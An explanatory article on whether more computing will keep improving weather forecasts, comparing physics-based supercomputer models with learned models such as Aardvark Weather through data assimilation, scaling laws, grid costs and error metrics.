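# Desktop Weather Models and Whether More Computing Will Keep Improving Forecasts

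## How weather forecasts are made and what the question asks

Weather forecasters estimate the future state of the atmosphere from measurements of its present state. Since the 1950s they have relied more and more on numerical weather prediction (NWP), in which a computer, usually a supercomputer, divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves the equations of atmospheric physics on it, step by step into the future. In the past few years they have also begun to use learned weather models daily. These are neural networks, fitted to decades of past weather, that predict the next state of the atmosphere without solving those equations.

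*End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (Allen, Markou and colleagues, 2025) presented Aardvark Weather, a machine-learning system that matched the United States' national physics-based forecast on many measures. AIhub's *End to end data driven weather prediction* (2025) said the system can produce a forecast in minutes on a desktop computer. Whether more computing power will keep making forecasts more accurate depends on which part of forecasting it is used for.

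### The stages of a forecast

A forecast that starts from noon UTC, the clock time that meteorologists share, is built from observations. According to *From space to forecast* (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, 2026), the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental forecasting centre, receives about 800 million observations a day and uses around 60 million after quality control, most of them from some 90 satellite instruments. The rest come from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys. Satellite instruments measure radiation, and the centre's software infers temperature and humidity from how different gases have affected it.

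Observations leave gaps, especially over oceans, deserts and the polar regions. Forecasting centres fill them by data assimilation, which combines new observations with a short earlier forecast to estimate the present state of the atmosphere. The Finnish Meteorological Institute's *Observations are the basis of it all* uses noon as an example. The model runs six hours forward from 06 UTC to produce a first guess, which the noon observations then correct, with allowance for errors in both. Suppose the first guess for one place is 14 degrees, with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer there reads 16, with a typical error of half a degree. If each is weighted in inverse proportion to its squared error, the thermometer gets four times the weight and the estimate is 15.6 degrees. ECMWF does something similar for the whole globe at once with a method called 4D-Var, which also uses observations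 spread over a period of time and keeps the result consistent with physical laws. Staff also compare the first guess with incoming reports to find faulty sensors, as ECMWF's *Behind every forecast* (2026) explains.

Meteorologists call the result the analysis, or the initial state. According to Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) in *WeatherNext 3*, the newest available analysis is always between 6 and 12 hours old, because global centres make one every six hours, wait up to three hours past its nominal time for observations, and need about three more hours to produce and publish it.

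The forecast model then carries the initial state forward in time. The lead time is the interval between the forecast's start and the time it is for. A forecast for Thursday noon that starts from Monday noon has a lead time of three days. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, small errors in the initial state can grow into very different weather several days later, and a single run can't show when this will happen. Centres therefore run an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts, called members, whose spread expresses the uncertainty. According to ECMWF's *Data assimilation*, the centre runs 51 members at a time, one from its best initial state and 50 from altered versions of it, and also alters the model. If 40 of the 51 members predict rain in a city on Saturday, the raw chance of rain is 78 per cent.

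The last step is making local forecasts. A global model's grid is too coarse for a particular valley or airport, so national weather services run finer regional models based on the global forecast, or correct that forecast statistically. For instance, they subtract two degrees at a station where the global model is always two degrees too warm. They also add their own observations and their forecasters' knowledge of the area.

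### What a learned model replaces

Most learned models take over just one stage of this chain, the forecast model. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, write the usual form as

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + f(x(t), x(t − Δt), …)

where x is the state of the atmosphere, Δt is a fixed step, commonly six hours, and f is the neural network. The network takes the present state, and often an earlier one, and returns the change over the next step. To reach longer lead times, the forecaster feeds each prediction back in as input, a procedure called rollout. A ten-day forecast in six-hour steps is a rollout of 40 steps, and an error at the third step becomes part of the input to the fourth.

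To fit f, developers need a long, gap-free record of the whole atmosphere. They get one from reanalysis, in which a centre runs data assimilation over decades of past observations to reconstruct past weather consistently. Most learned models train on ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, which has a wind value for an empty stretch of the Pacific at 06 UTC on any day of 1985, whether or not a ship was near. ECMWF has begun producing its successor, ERA6, and its *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) puts the first release towards the end of 2027.

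Beucler and colleagues note that the top-scoring learned models still depend on physics-based modelling in several ways. Developers train and evaluate them on reanalyses, the initial state generally comes from data assimilation in a physics-based model, and at lead times of several weeks physics-based forecasts often serve as inputs too. ECMWF, for example, runs its own learned model, AIFS, from the analysis of its physics-based system. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that when the centre prepared a major upgrade of that system in 2026, the new analysis raised errors in near-surface temperature by up to 20 per cent in the existing AIFS, whose network had not changed. The developers had to tune a new version on samples of the new analysis to remove most of the added error.

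Similarly, the United States' weather agency starts its learned ensemble from the same altered initial states as its physics-based one (NOAA, 2025). Google's WeatherNext 3, in operation since 2026, takes in hourly satellite images directly, but Rasp and colleagues still also feed it two physics-based analyses.

Aardvark is one exception. It uses neural networks to create its initial state from raw observations, make the forecast, and produce local values for weather stations. Allen and colleagues did train it on ERA5, so physics entered through the training data. ECMWF's experimental AI-DOP goes further, using no analysis and no reanalysis in training. It steps through the latest 30 hours of observations in six-hour windows and forecasts from there. As of November 2026, it was a real-time prototype using a limited subset of the available observations, according to ECMWF's *From observations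 to forecasts* (2026).

If a learned model starts from a centre's analysis, its short running time understates the computing a forecast takes, because it leaves out the supercomputer work behind that analysis. Aardvark does not need such an analysis, which is a large part of why its result drew attention.

### Measuring error and computing

The most common measure of accuracy is the root mean square error (RMSE). It is calculated by squaring the difference between forecast and reference at every grid point, averaging the squares to get the mean squared error (MSE), and taking the square root. If a temperature forecast misses by 1, 1, 1 and 3 degrees at four places, the squares average 3 and the RMSE is about 1.7 degrees. This is higher than the plain average miss of 1.5 degrees because squaring gives larger errors more weight. On a global grid, the average also weights each point by the area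 it covers, since cells get smaller towards the poles.

Two features of RMSE affect what "more accurate" means. First, the reference used for scoring is usually an estimate itself. ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, HRES, has an error above zero at a lead time of zero when scored against ERA5, because its own analysis differs from ERA5. Second, squaring the errors gives cautious forecasts better scores. Suppose a storm will bring winds of 20 metres per second to one of two towns, with even odds, and calm to the other. A forecaster who picks a town and is right half the time has an average squared error of 200. One who forecasts 10 at both towns, which cannot happen, has an average of 100. Beucler and colleagues explain that the mean of the possible outcomes minimises squared error, so models trained to minimise it tend to produce smooth fields with weakened extremes. For ensembles,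 researchers mostly use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole spread of members with what happened and is also better when lower.

Training compute is the arithmetic done once to fit a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. The experiments in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which trained five model designs at various sizes, used more than 430,000 hours of graphics-processor time. Inference compute is the arithmetic done each time a trained model makes a forecast. NOAA's learned model produces a 16-day forecast with about 0.3 per cent of the computing that the agency's physics-based global forecast, GFS, requires. That figure covers only inference, and TechSpot noted that the agency's savings leave out the energy used for training. A physics-based model has no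 comparable training stage, so nearly all of its computing is done on the day of the forecast.

### The power law

Researchers who ask how error depends on computing usually fit a scaling law, a power law that relates a model's error to its size, its data or its training compute. For compute it reads

L = a·C^(−b)

where L is the error, C the compute, a a constant that sets the overall height of the curve, and b the scaling exponent, which sets how fast error falls as compute grows. Taking logarithms turns it into log L = log a − b·log C, a straight line with slope −b. That is why these studies plot both axes on logarithmic scales and look for a line.

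With b = 0.1, ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.1), or 0.79, which cuts it by about 21 per cent. An RMSE of 2.0 degrees becomes 1.59. The next tenfold increase cuts the error by the same proportion, to 1.26, so the second step uses ten times as much compute as the first but removes less error. Halving the error takes 2^10, or 1,024, times the compute at this exponent, compared with four times at b = 0.5.

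The exponent depends on which error measure the formula uses. RMSE is the square root of MSE, so its exponent is half the exponent for MSE on the same forecasts. The 21 per cent cut in RMSE above, for example, is a 37 per cent cut in squared error. Yu and colleagues fit a squared error, while Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang (2026), in *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data*, fit RMSE, so their exponents cannot be compared directly without converting one of them.

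The formula also has no lower limit on error, so extending it far enough gives an error of zero, which nobody expects when forecasting a chaotic atmosphere. A fitted law therefore describes the measured range, and applying it beyond that range is a guess.

### Three claims, a level and a slope

The argument at issue is roughly that more computing will keep making weather forecasts more accurate, because a desktop-scale learned model has matched a supercomputer and AI systems improve with more computing.

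The middle step comes from a well-known essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton. Cook (2025), in *Rich Sutton’s bitter lesson of AI*, quotes its opening, which concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Econlib's *Learning the bitter lesson in 2026* repeats the standard example of chess, in which brute-force search on special hardware beat programs built on human chess knowledge. Learned weather models look like a natural next case, since they drop the hand-written physics, and Yu and colleagues report an expectation that such models will soon grow rapidly "by scaling toward practical limits". But Sutton's lesson is about methods that improve as computing grows, and Aardvark made news for how little computing it needs.

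The conclusion runs together three claims:

1. A good forecast has become cheap to run.
2. More training compute lowers forecast error.
3. More inference compute lowers forecast error, whether it goes into more ensemble members, a finer grid or more passes through the network.

Any of these could be true without the others. A centre might find that its learned model needs very little computing to run, that using ten times as much computing for training improves it noticeably, and that doubling the ensemble barely changes the score. Another centre might find the opposite about training and ensemble size.

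The claims also need different evidence. A single result like Aardvark's shows how much error a model makes with a given amount of computing, which is the right sort of evidence for the claim that forecasting can take little computing. The claims about training and inference compute are about how error changes when only the amount of computing changes. For example, a model with an RMSE of 2.0 degrees could lie on either of two hypothetical curves of error against computing, one nearly flat (b = 0.02) and one steep (b = 0.2).

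| Compute, relative to the known model | RMSE on the flat curve | RMSE on the steep curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 2.19 | 5.02 |
| 1/10 | 2.09 | 3.17 |
| **1** | **2.00** | **2.00** |
| 10 | 1.91 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 1.82 | 0.80 |

Someone who has only the middle row cannot tell which curve the model is on, because one measurement gives one equation with two unknowns, a and b, and every value of b has an a that fits. A hundredfold increase in computing reduces the error by less than two tenths of a degree on the flat curve and by more than half on the steep one.

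The supercomputer forecast, GFS, and Aardvark work by different methods and belong to different curves, so a line drawn between them doesn't show how error changes with computing. That line is nearly flat, because the two systems have similar errors despite using enormously different amounts of computing, but concluding from it that computing hardly matters is no better than the optimistic reading. A new method can lower a, which shifts the whole curve down, without showing how steep the curve is. Kiefer and colleagues recount an early survey of neural networks by Hestness and colleagues, in which many design changes mostly moved the height of the curve, while the exponent depended strongly on the task.

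Measuring a slope requires training the same design on the same kind of data at several compute budgets. An RMSE of 2.0 at one budget and 1.8 at ten times that budget would give b = log(2.0/1.8)/log(10), about 0.05. The slope also depends on how the extra compute is split between a bigger network and more training samples, and a bad split makes the curve look flatter than it needs to be. The compute-optimal split gives the lowest error for a fixed training compute. *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (Subramanian, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) criticizes earlier weather studies for not looking for this split, which made it hard to tell true scaling laws from accidents of design, data or budget. A single model can also have more than one slope. Kiefer and colleagues found that their model's slope became flatter as the lead time grew.

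## What physics-based forecasts cost and what added computing has bought

Physics-based forecasting has the longest record of computing and accuracy rising together. Forecasters have kept moving to faster computers since the 1950s, and they check their forecasts against the actual weather every day. They have used much of the added power to run finer grids, and simple geometry determines how much more computing a finer grid needs.

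### The cost of a finer grid

A global model divides the atmosphere into columns of air and each column into levels. Halving the spacing between columns quadruples their number, because it doubles the count in both horizontal directions. *IFS*, a data page from the German Climate Computing Centre (DKRZ), lists the column counts for two grids of the Integrated Forecasting System, ECMWF's physics-based model. The grid with 9 km spacing has 6,599,680 columns, and one with half that spacing has 26,306,560, or 3.99 times as many.

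A finer grid also needs shorter time steps. In a simple scheme, the calculation becomes unstable if the wind carries air across more than about one cell in a step, so halving the spacing doubles the number of steps. ECMWF avoids this strict limit with a semi-Lagrangian scheme, which traces each parcel of air back to where it was one step earlier. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) reports that the centre's 16 km model took ten-minute steps, in which a jet-stream wind of 100 metres per second travels 60 km. Finer grids still had shorter steps, as the ensemble of the time, at 30 to 60 km, took 30-minute steps.

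Four times the columns and twice the steps come to 8 times the work, or 16 if the number of levels doubles too. In general,

W = k·M·L·T / Δx³

where W is the work, M the number of ensemble members, L the number of levels, T the length of the forecast and Δx the grid spacing. The factor k stands for the cost of the calculations at each point.

Going from 9 km to 1 km multiplies the work by 9³, or 729, and raising the number of levels from 137 to 200 brings that to about 1,060. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives a figure of 2,000 for a 1 km model with 200 levels and 100 variables. The factor k has also grown. Models use approximate formulas for processes too small for the grid, such as individual clouds. By 2010, when *Increasing NOAA's computational capacity to improve global forecast modeling* (Hamill, Whitaker and colleagues) argued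 for a bigger computer, these formulas took far more computing than the basic equations of motion.

### What ECMWF runs

All 51 members of ECMWF's main ensemble use a 9 km grid with 137 levels, according to ECMWF's configuration table. Older studies use the name HRES for the control forecast, the member that starts from the unaltered initial state. ECMWF dropped that name in its May 2026 upgrade but kept the grid spacing, according to its *Forecaster User Guide*.

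The grid has about 904 million points, and 51 copies of it have 46 billion. *Fifty years of Earth system modelling at ECMWF* reports 452 billion simulated values at any one moment, or about ten per point. An early version with 208 km spacing and 19 levels had fewer than a million. By the formula above, the changes in spacing, levels and members have multiplied the work by about 4.5 million, not counting any increase in k.

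The centre runs this ensemble four times a day, forecasting up to 15 days ahead (ECMWF, 2025). It also makes a daily 46-day forecast with 101 members on a 36 km grid. Because that grid spacing is four times as wide as the main ensemble's, each simulated day takes about 1/64 as much computing per member. The 46-day forecast therefore takes about a tenth of the computing of one 15-day run of the main ensemble, even though it has twice as many members and covers three times as many days.

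Data assimilation requires further computing. In 4D-Var, the software runs the model across a 12-hour window, compares the result with the observations, adjusts the starting state and repeats the process. In 2015, Bauer and colleagues put the total at around 100 passes, equivalent to 50 simulated days, although the repeated passes use a coarser grid than the forecast. The software also made about 10 million calculations of what satellite instruments should have measured if the model were right. ECMWF also runs an ensemble of assimilations to estimate how uncertain the starting state is. In the upgrade before the 2026 one, ECMWF refined the grid for the repeated passes from about 100 km to about 50 km for most members of that ensemble, so each pass takes about eight times as much computing.

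The centre does all of this in Bologna, on a machine with 1,040,384 processor cores and 240 graphics processors. *Virtual Computer Hall tour* (Langlois, 2026) describes it as four separate clusters with 7,680 compute nodes in total. No single forecast uses a million cores, and ECMWF's description of the facility's design reports that jobs needing fewer than 8,000 cores use 90 per cent of the resources.

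Weather centres also use a large share of their supercomputers for purposes other than producing forecasts. Hamill and colleagues estimated in 2010 that a 50-member ensemble at 15 km would need about 50,000 cores to finish a ten-day forecast in an hour. They asked for 150,000 cores, which included 50,000 for backup and testing and another 50,000 for research. Comparing a desktop computer with a whole supercomputer therefore exaggerates the difference in the computing needed for one forecast.

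### Why more processors do not give a proportional speed-up

A forecast has to be ready in time to be useful, so centres spread the work over many processors. But some of the work has to run in sequence. If that part is 1 per cent of a program, 100 processors make the program about 50 times faster and 1,000 processors about 91 times faster. No number of processors can make it more than 100 times faster. Processors also have to exchange data, because the weather in one part of the grid affects the weather in neighbouring parts.

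In September 2026 the technology company Sugon and a centre of the China Meteorological Administration announced that the Chinese model MCV had completed a ten-day global forecast at 5 km within an hour. Xinhua reported the run in *China's AI supercluster completes 10-day global forecast in under an hour* (2026), where "AI supercluster" refers to the computer; MCV is a conventional numerical model. A 5 km forecast takes nearly six times as much computation as a 9 km forecast with the same number of levels. The article explains that on denser grids the computing units exchange far more data and must write results to storage promptly, so adding processors may not speed up the forecast in proportion.

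Sugon and its partner announced a running time but no error score, so the run shows that a 5 km global forecast can meet a daily schedule, but not whether it is more accurate than one at 9 km. Bauer and colleagues thought it unclear whether even a 1 km grid would remove the errors that come from convection, the rising air that produces showers and thunderstorms. They also expected electricity to become a constraint, because a likely future system would be a computing task 100 to 1,000 times larger and need about ten times more power. They estimated that a centre like ECMWF could afford at most about 20 megavolt-amperes.

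### Seventy years of computing and accuracy

In 1954 meteorologists in Stockholm began making forecasts on a Swedish computer, BESK, using a single-level model that covered one region. *From short-range barotropic modelling to extended-range global weather prediction* (Bengtsson, 1999) compares that model with ECMWF's model of 1998. The newer model needed about 170,000 times as many calculations per forecast day, and the useful range had grown from 1 day to between 6 and 9. The useful range therefore grew by between 1 and 1.5 days for each tenfold increase in computing.

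Later gains took more computing. Bauer and colleagues found that forecasts for 3 to 10 days ahead had improved by about one day per decade, so that a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. Computing power had grown about tenfold every five years since the 1980s, so each extra day of lead time came with about a hundredfold increase in computing power.

Their measure of skill is the anomaly correlation, which compares the forecast and actual departures from the normal weather for the season, here in the height of the 500 hPa pressure level, about 5 km up. They count a forecast as useful if the correlation is above 60 per cent. ECMWF made this rate of progress its official target, according to Rodwell and Jung's *Diagnostics at ECMWF* (2009). The gains continued for at least a decade and a half after Bengtsson judged in 1999 that progress was slowing as forecasts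 neared the limit of predictability.

NOAA slides from 2015 describe the same pattern as linear improvement from exponentially growing computer power. Thompson and colleagues estimated the rate for temperature. They combined NOAA's figures for its computing capacity since the 1950s with its average error in forecasting daily maximum and minimum temperatures. The error three days ahead fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017, and capacity grew by about half each year. For this lead time they fitted a straight line to 22 data points:

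error = 5.00 − 0.33·log₁₀(C)

where C is capacity in gigaflops, or billions of operations per second. Each tenfold increase in capacity goes with a fall of a third of a degree. The slopes for four to seven days ahead are similar, between 0.30 and 0.36. Computing accounts for 94 per cent of the variation in error at three days and 73 per cent at seven.

This line would reach zero error at around 10¹⁵ gigaflops, so it can't hold indefinitely. Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law, with an exponent b of about 0.036 for three-day forecasts and 0.024 for seven-day forecasts. Under this fit, a tenfold increase in computing removes about 8 per cent of the error at three days and 5 per cent at seven. Halving the three-day error would take about 300 million times as much computing. These exponents are close to the 0.02 used for the flatter hypothetical curve in the previous section.

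### How much of the gain came from computing

Computing and accuracy both rose steadily for decades, and any two steady trends will correlate strongly whether or not one causes the other. To account for this, Thompson and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the changes from one data point to the next. They still found an effect for three-day forecasts, of 0.21 degrees per tenfold increase in computing. The estimates for four to seven days ahead were smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

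I would not read too much into that failure, if only because the test is a hard one.

Thompson and colleagues point out that it captures only immediate effects, while modellers need time to make use of a new machine. The weather also adds noise. ECMWF once investigated why HRES scores had stopped rising for a time, even though tests of each upgrade had shown gains, and listed changes in the atmosphere's predictability among the possible reasons.

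To show that more computing causes better forecasts, Thompson and colleagues rely mainly on experiments by the forecasting centres. NOAA, for instance, can take a calculation that has to finish in one hour, let it run for two, and see whether the forecast improves. One of the two works they cite for such experiments is the white paper by Hamill and colleagues, who make the more limited claim that more computing is "necessary but not sufficient".

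The effect of better observations is the easiest to isolate, because a centre can rerun one fixed forecasting system on observations from different years. ECMWF reran its 1994 system on observations from 1979 to 1993. Bengtsson reports that the useful range stayed at about 7 days throughout, while that of the forecasts ECMWF issued at the time improved by about a day. The United States' forecasting centre ran a similar test on five-day forecasts. With observations from 1972, its 1972 model had an anomaly correlation of 0.45 and its 1995 model reached 0.7. The 1995 model reached 0.8 with observations from 1990. Better models and assimilation thus added 0.25, and 18 years of better observations added 0.1.

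Källén and Magnusson (2013), in *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, modelled how forecast errors grow and reached a similar result for the previous 30 years of ECMWF forecasts. Improvements to the model contributed most, better initial states contributed a lot around 2000, and changes in the available observations contributed less.

These results probably understate how much observations can improve forecasts. Källén and Magnusson's comparison covers only the satellite era and the middle latitudes, and Bengtsson's scores are for the Northern Hemisphere. In the Southern Hemisphere, which has far fewer weather stations, forecasts caught up with northern ones after 1999. Bauer and colleagues attribute this to better use of satellite data through variational assimilation, the family of methods that includes 4D-Var. The satellite data was valuable because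 centres had a method that could use it, and that method needed a lot of computing.

A fixed system can isolate the effect of better observations, but it can't show how much of the remaining improvement came from computing and how much from ideas. The most direct evidence on that question is a Canadian experiment that Hamill and colleagues describe. Refining the grid from 100 km to 33 km, with nothing else in the model changed, reduced errors by about as much as replacing an older assimilation method, 3D-Var, with 4D-Var. Doing both helped more than either alone. Both changes require much more computing. A threefold finer grid takes about 27 times as much, and 4D-Var takes 10 to 100 times as much as 3D-Var.

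In a 2009 test, NOAA researchers made their ensemble's grid three times finer and gave it a more advanced assimilation method. The error in its three-day forecast of 500 hPa height in the Northern Hemisphere fell from 40.0 to 36.2 metres. This closed about half the gap with ECMWF's ensemble, which had nearly the same resolution and an error of 32.4 metres. Hamill and colleagues mention several other advantages that ECMWF had, including more staff working on model physics and a wider range of observations.

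*IFS upgrade brings many improvements and unifies medium-range resolutions* (Lang, Schepers and Rodwell, 2023) describes ECMWF's upgrade of June 2023, which halved the ensemble's grid spacing from 18 to 9 km and also changed the model physics and the assimilation. HRES received those other changes too, but its grid was already at 9 km, so it can serve as a rough control. Most of the ensemble's upper-air scores improved by 1 to 3 per cent, and so did those of HRES in the northern hemisphere and the tropics. There is therefore little sign that the finer grid brought a large benefit at those heights.

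The finer grid mattered more near the ground and in storms. Most of the ensemble's surface scores improved by 2 to 6 per cent, while some of HRES's temperature scores got slightly worse. The ensemble's errors in the central pressure of tropical cyclones fell by about 20 per cent, but HRES's cyclone forecasts hardly changed. A finer grid can represent the steep pressure gradients around a cyclone's centre, and the hills and coasts that shape local weather.

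The table converts these results into scaling exponents, assuming that the computing needed for finer grids follows the cube rule and that each improvement came entirely from added computing.

| Forecast | Source | Increase in computing | Fall in error | Exponent b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA temperature, 3 days ahead | Thompson and colleagues | 10 times | 8% | 0.036 |
| NOAA temperature, 7 days ahead | Thompson and colleagues | 10 times | 5% | 0.024 |
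| NOAA 500 hPa height, 3 days ahead | Hamill and colleagues | at least 27 times | 9% | at most 0.03 |
| ECMWF ensemble, upper air | Lang and colleagues | about 8 times | 1–3% | 0.005–0.015 |
| ECMWF ensemble, surface | Lang and colleagues | about 8 times | 2–6% | 0.01–0.03 |
| ECMWF ensemble, cyclone pressure | Lang and colleagues | about 8 times | 20% | 0.11 |

The rows use different error measures, so small differences between them mean little. Every exponent except the one for cyclone pressure is below 0.04, and better methods also contributed to several of these improvements. More computing has improved physics-based forecasts slowly, and centres could keep improving them because computing power grew so fast.

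The credit may be impossible to divide exactly. Bauer and colleagues explain that a more accurate model produces a better first guess, which improves the assimilation and so lets the centre use more observations. Computing contributes at each stage.

### What carries over to learned models

Nearly all the computing in this record went into running physics-based models, where extra computing mostly goes to finer spatial detail, more ensemble members or better data assimilation. Extra training compute for a learned model allows a larger network or more training samples. Any reduction in error then comes from the network fitting past weather better, and the cube rule does not determine how fast the error falls. An exponent of 0.03 for physics-based forecasts is therefore no guide to the exponent for learned ones, which could be higher or lower.

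The difference in method also explains how a learned model can need so little computing to run without contradicting the historical record. A network that steps forward six hours at a time takes 36 times fewer steps than a model with ten-minute steps. It can also use a much coarser grid. The first operational version of ECMWF's learned model, AIFS, had 36 km spacing and 13 levels, or about 170 times fewer points than the physics-based model's grid. Aardvark also needs little computing to run because it replaces the physics-based calculation.

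Many learned models start from a physics-based analysis, so they can also benefit when a centre uses more computing for data assimilation and gets a more accurate initial state. They may need retuning first.

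## What the desktop-scale model matched and what it cost

Aardvark Weather produces its own initial state from raw observations, so running a forecast doesn't require a supercomputer. But physics-based forecasting supplied both the reanalysis Aardvark was trained on and the forecasts it was compared with, which affects what "matching" a supercomputer forecast means.

### From raw observations to a local forecast

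Allen and colleagues built Aardvark from three parts that run one after another. The first, an encoder, turns observations into an initial state on a global grid with 1.5° spacing, or about 167 km at the equator. That state has 24 variables, which do not include rain. Twenty are temperature, humidity, geopotential (a measure of how high a given pressure level lies) and two wind components, each at four levels of the upper air. The other four are temperature, pressure and the two wind components near the surface.

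The observations come from about 8,700 weather stations, from ships and buoys, from balloons at 1,375 sites and from satellites. Some satellite instruments are sounders, whose radiation readings reflect temperature and humidity at different heights, and the encoder takes in these readings directly. Aardvark uses about 8 per cent of the observations available to physics-based systems.

Stations and balloons are scattered, but the main network in the encoder needs a regular grid. An earlier layer therefore spreads each type of measurement over nearby grid points. It also produces a map of how densely the measurements cover each area, which distinguishes a reading of zero from no reading.

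Data assimilation corrects a first guess, but the encoder starts afresh each time from observations of the past 1 to 24 hours, depending on the instrument. Allen and colleagues chose this design because networks that carry their own earlier output forward are hard to train. The encoder therefore loses whatever older observations could have added, although Allen and colleagues cite an estimate that a conventional system's effective memory is as short as four days.

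The processor, which runs next, is a chain of ten networks, one for each day of the forecast. Each network takes the state for one day and predicts the change over the next 24 hours. Finally, the decoder uses information about the local terrain to turn the gridded forecast into a temperature or wind speed at a particular weather station.

Training data was scarce because many satellite instruments have short records. Aardvark's observations begin in 2007, while ERA5 gave Allen and colleagues usable global states from 1979. They first trained the encoder to turn observations into the matching ERA5 state, and the processor to turn one day's ERA5 state into the next day's. They then fine-tuned the processor, training it further on slightly different data. The first day's network learned to work from the encoder's imperfect states, the second day's network from the first one's output, and so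 on to day ten. The decoder learned from the processor's forecasts and station readings. Each part therefore trained on the kind of input it would get in use.

### The scores for 2018

Allen and colleagues tested Aardvark on data from 2018, which they had kept out of its training. They averaged the GFS and HRES forecasts onto the 1.5° grid and measured all three systems' errors against ERA5. Aardvark matched or beat GFS at most lead times for the eight main variables, except for geopotential at 500 hPa. For most variables it approached the accuracy of HRES. It did worst high in the atmosphere and at short lead times, possibly because its observations are concentrated near the ground.

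The July 2024 preprint gives more detail and makes stronger claims. There, Aardvark beat GFS at every lead time for near-surface temperature, temperature at 850 hPa (about 1.5 km up) and sea-level pressure. For near-surface wind, it matched GFS up to day four and beat it from day five. It also overtook HRES for several variables, at lead times ranging from day five for humidity to day eight for temperature at 850 hPa. For 500 hPa geopotential, it trailed both systems out to day eight.

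The preprint interpolated the physics-based forecasts to a 1.41° grid, while the published paper used conservative regridding, which averages everything inside each coarse cell. Interpolation can leave detail in a forecast that is too fine for the coarse grid to represent, and the resulting distortion counts against the finer model. Allen and colleagues switched to averaging to avoid giving Aardvark an unfair advantage. The published paper makes more modest claims about how Aardvark compares with HRES, and its comparison is more reliable.

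The test also favours Aardvark over HRES by using ERA5 as the reference, because Aardvark trained on ERA5. But it puts Aardvark at a disadvantage too, because the physics-based systems use some observations from after the forecast's start time and Aardvark used none. *HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) found that choices like these can shift a system's apparent skill by 12 to 24 hours of lead time. Physics-based forecasting takes about a decade to gain a day of lead time, so a narrow win or loss in such a test is weak evidence of which system is better.

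### Why blurred forecasts score well

A storm forecast in the wrong place counts as two errors, one where it was forecast and one where it hit. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Because of it, a forecaster who is unsure which of two towns a storm will hit can expect a lower squared error by spreading the forecast across both. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) gives a short derivation of how much of this blurring minimizes squared error.

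Take one weather variable, measured as a departure from its average and scaled so that its natural swings have a standard deviation of 1. Let s be the standard deviation of the forecast's swings and ρ the correlation between forecast and weather. The expected squared error is

MSE = s² + 1 − 2sρ

A realistic forecast has swings as large as the weather's, so s = 1 and the error is 2 − 2ρ. But the error is lowest, at 1 − ρ², when s = ρ. If the correlation ρ is 0.6, the best-scoring forecast has swings only 60 per cent as large as the real ones. It contains no more information than the realistic forecast, since the correlation is the same.

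| Correlation ρ | RMSE of realistic forecast | RMSE of blurred forecast | Reduction from blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.316 | 0.312 | 1% |
| 0.8 | 0.632 | 0.600 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 0.894 | 0.800 | 11% |
| 0.3 | 1.183 | 0.954 | 19% |

Correlation falls as the lead time grows, so blurring brings little advantage on day one and a lot by day ten.

Small weather features are the most sensitive to position errors. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) treats a feature as a wave of amplitude A with ℓ cycles around the globe. If the forecast misplaces it by an angle Δθ, the squared error is A²[1 − cos(ℓΔθ)], which for small shifts grows with the square of ℓ. The paper calculates that a 50 km displacement produces 1,600 times as much squared error for a cluster of thunderstorms (ℓ = 200) as for a planetary wave (ℓ = 5). That figure uses the small-shift approximation, and the full cosine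 gives about 1,300. Leaving out the thunderstorm wave would produce an error of A²/2, half as much as forecasting it 50 km off, so a network trained on squared error will tend to flatten it.

Subich and colleagues measured the effect in GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind. Its grid spacing is a quarter of a degree, or about 28 km, but the finest scale at which its forecasts still vary realistically, called its effective resolution, was 1,250 km. They improved this to 160 km by fine-tuning the model with an error measure that treats the strength of features separately from their position.

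Physics-based models produce realistic swings because they solve the equations of motion, and nobody tunes them to minimise RMSE. *WeatherMesh-3* (2025), a paper on another learned model, warns that comparisons with HRES should be read with this in mind, and that a blurrier forecast with a slightly better RMSE is often less useful.

Allen and colleagues acknowledge that tuning the processor to reduce errors several days ahead blurs Aardvark's forecasts at longer lead times. After examining how strongly the forecasts vary at different scales, they concluded that the forecasts still hold a meaningful signal at long lead times. Gupta and colleagues are more critical, arguing that Aardvark matches or exceeds HRES only at the longest lead times, where its fields are visibly smoothed. The table above suggests that their criticism has some merit, since blurring alone could produce an advantage of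 10 or 20 per cent there. Blurring could not explain much of a win over GFS on day one or two, when the correlation for large-scale variables is high. Aardvark's early advantage over GFS in temperature is therefore better evidence of skill than its later gains against HRES.

At long lead times, a fairer comparison for Aardvark would be the mean of a physics-based ensemble, which is also smooth because averaging the members removes features that differ between them. Gupta and colleagues list scores for both Aardvark and the ensemble mean, though they read Aardvark's off its published graphs. The table below gives RMSE, with geopotential converted to height in metres.

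| | Aardvark (2018, 1.5° grid) | ECMWF ensemble mean (2022, 1° grid) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 hPa height, initial state | 6.3 m | 2.7 m |
| 500 hPa height, 1 day ahead | 9.5 m | 4.8 m |
| 500 hPa height, 5 days ahead | 46 m | 29 m |
| Temperature at 850 hPa, 1 day ahead | 1.0 °C | 0.77 °C |
| Temperature at 850 hPa, 5 days ahead | 2.2 °C | 1.6 °C |

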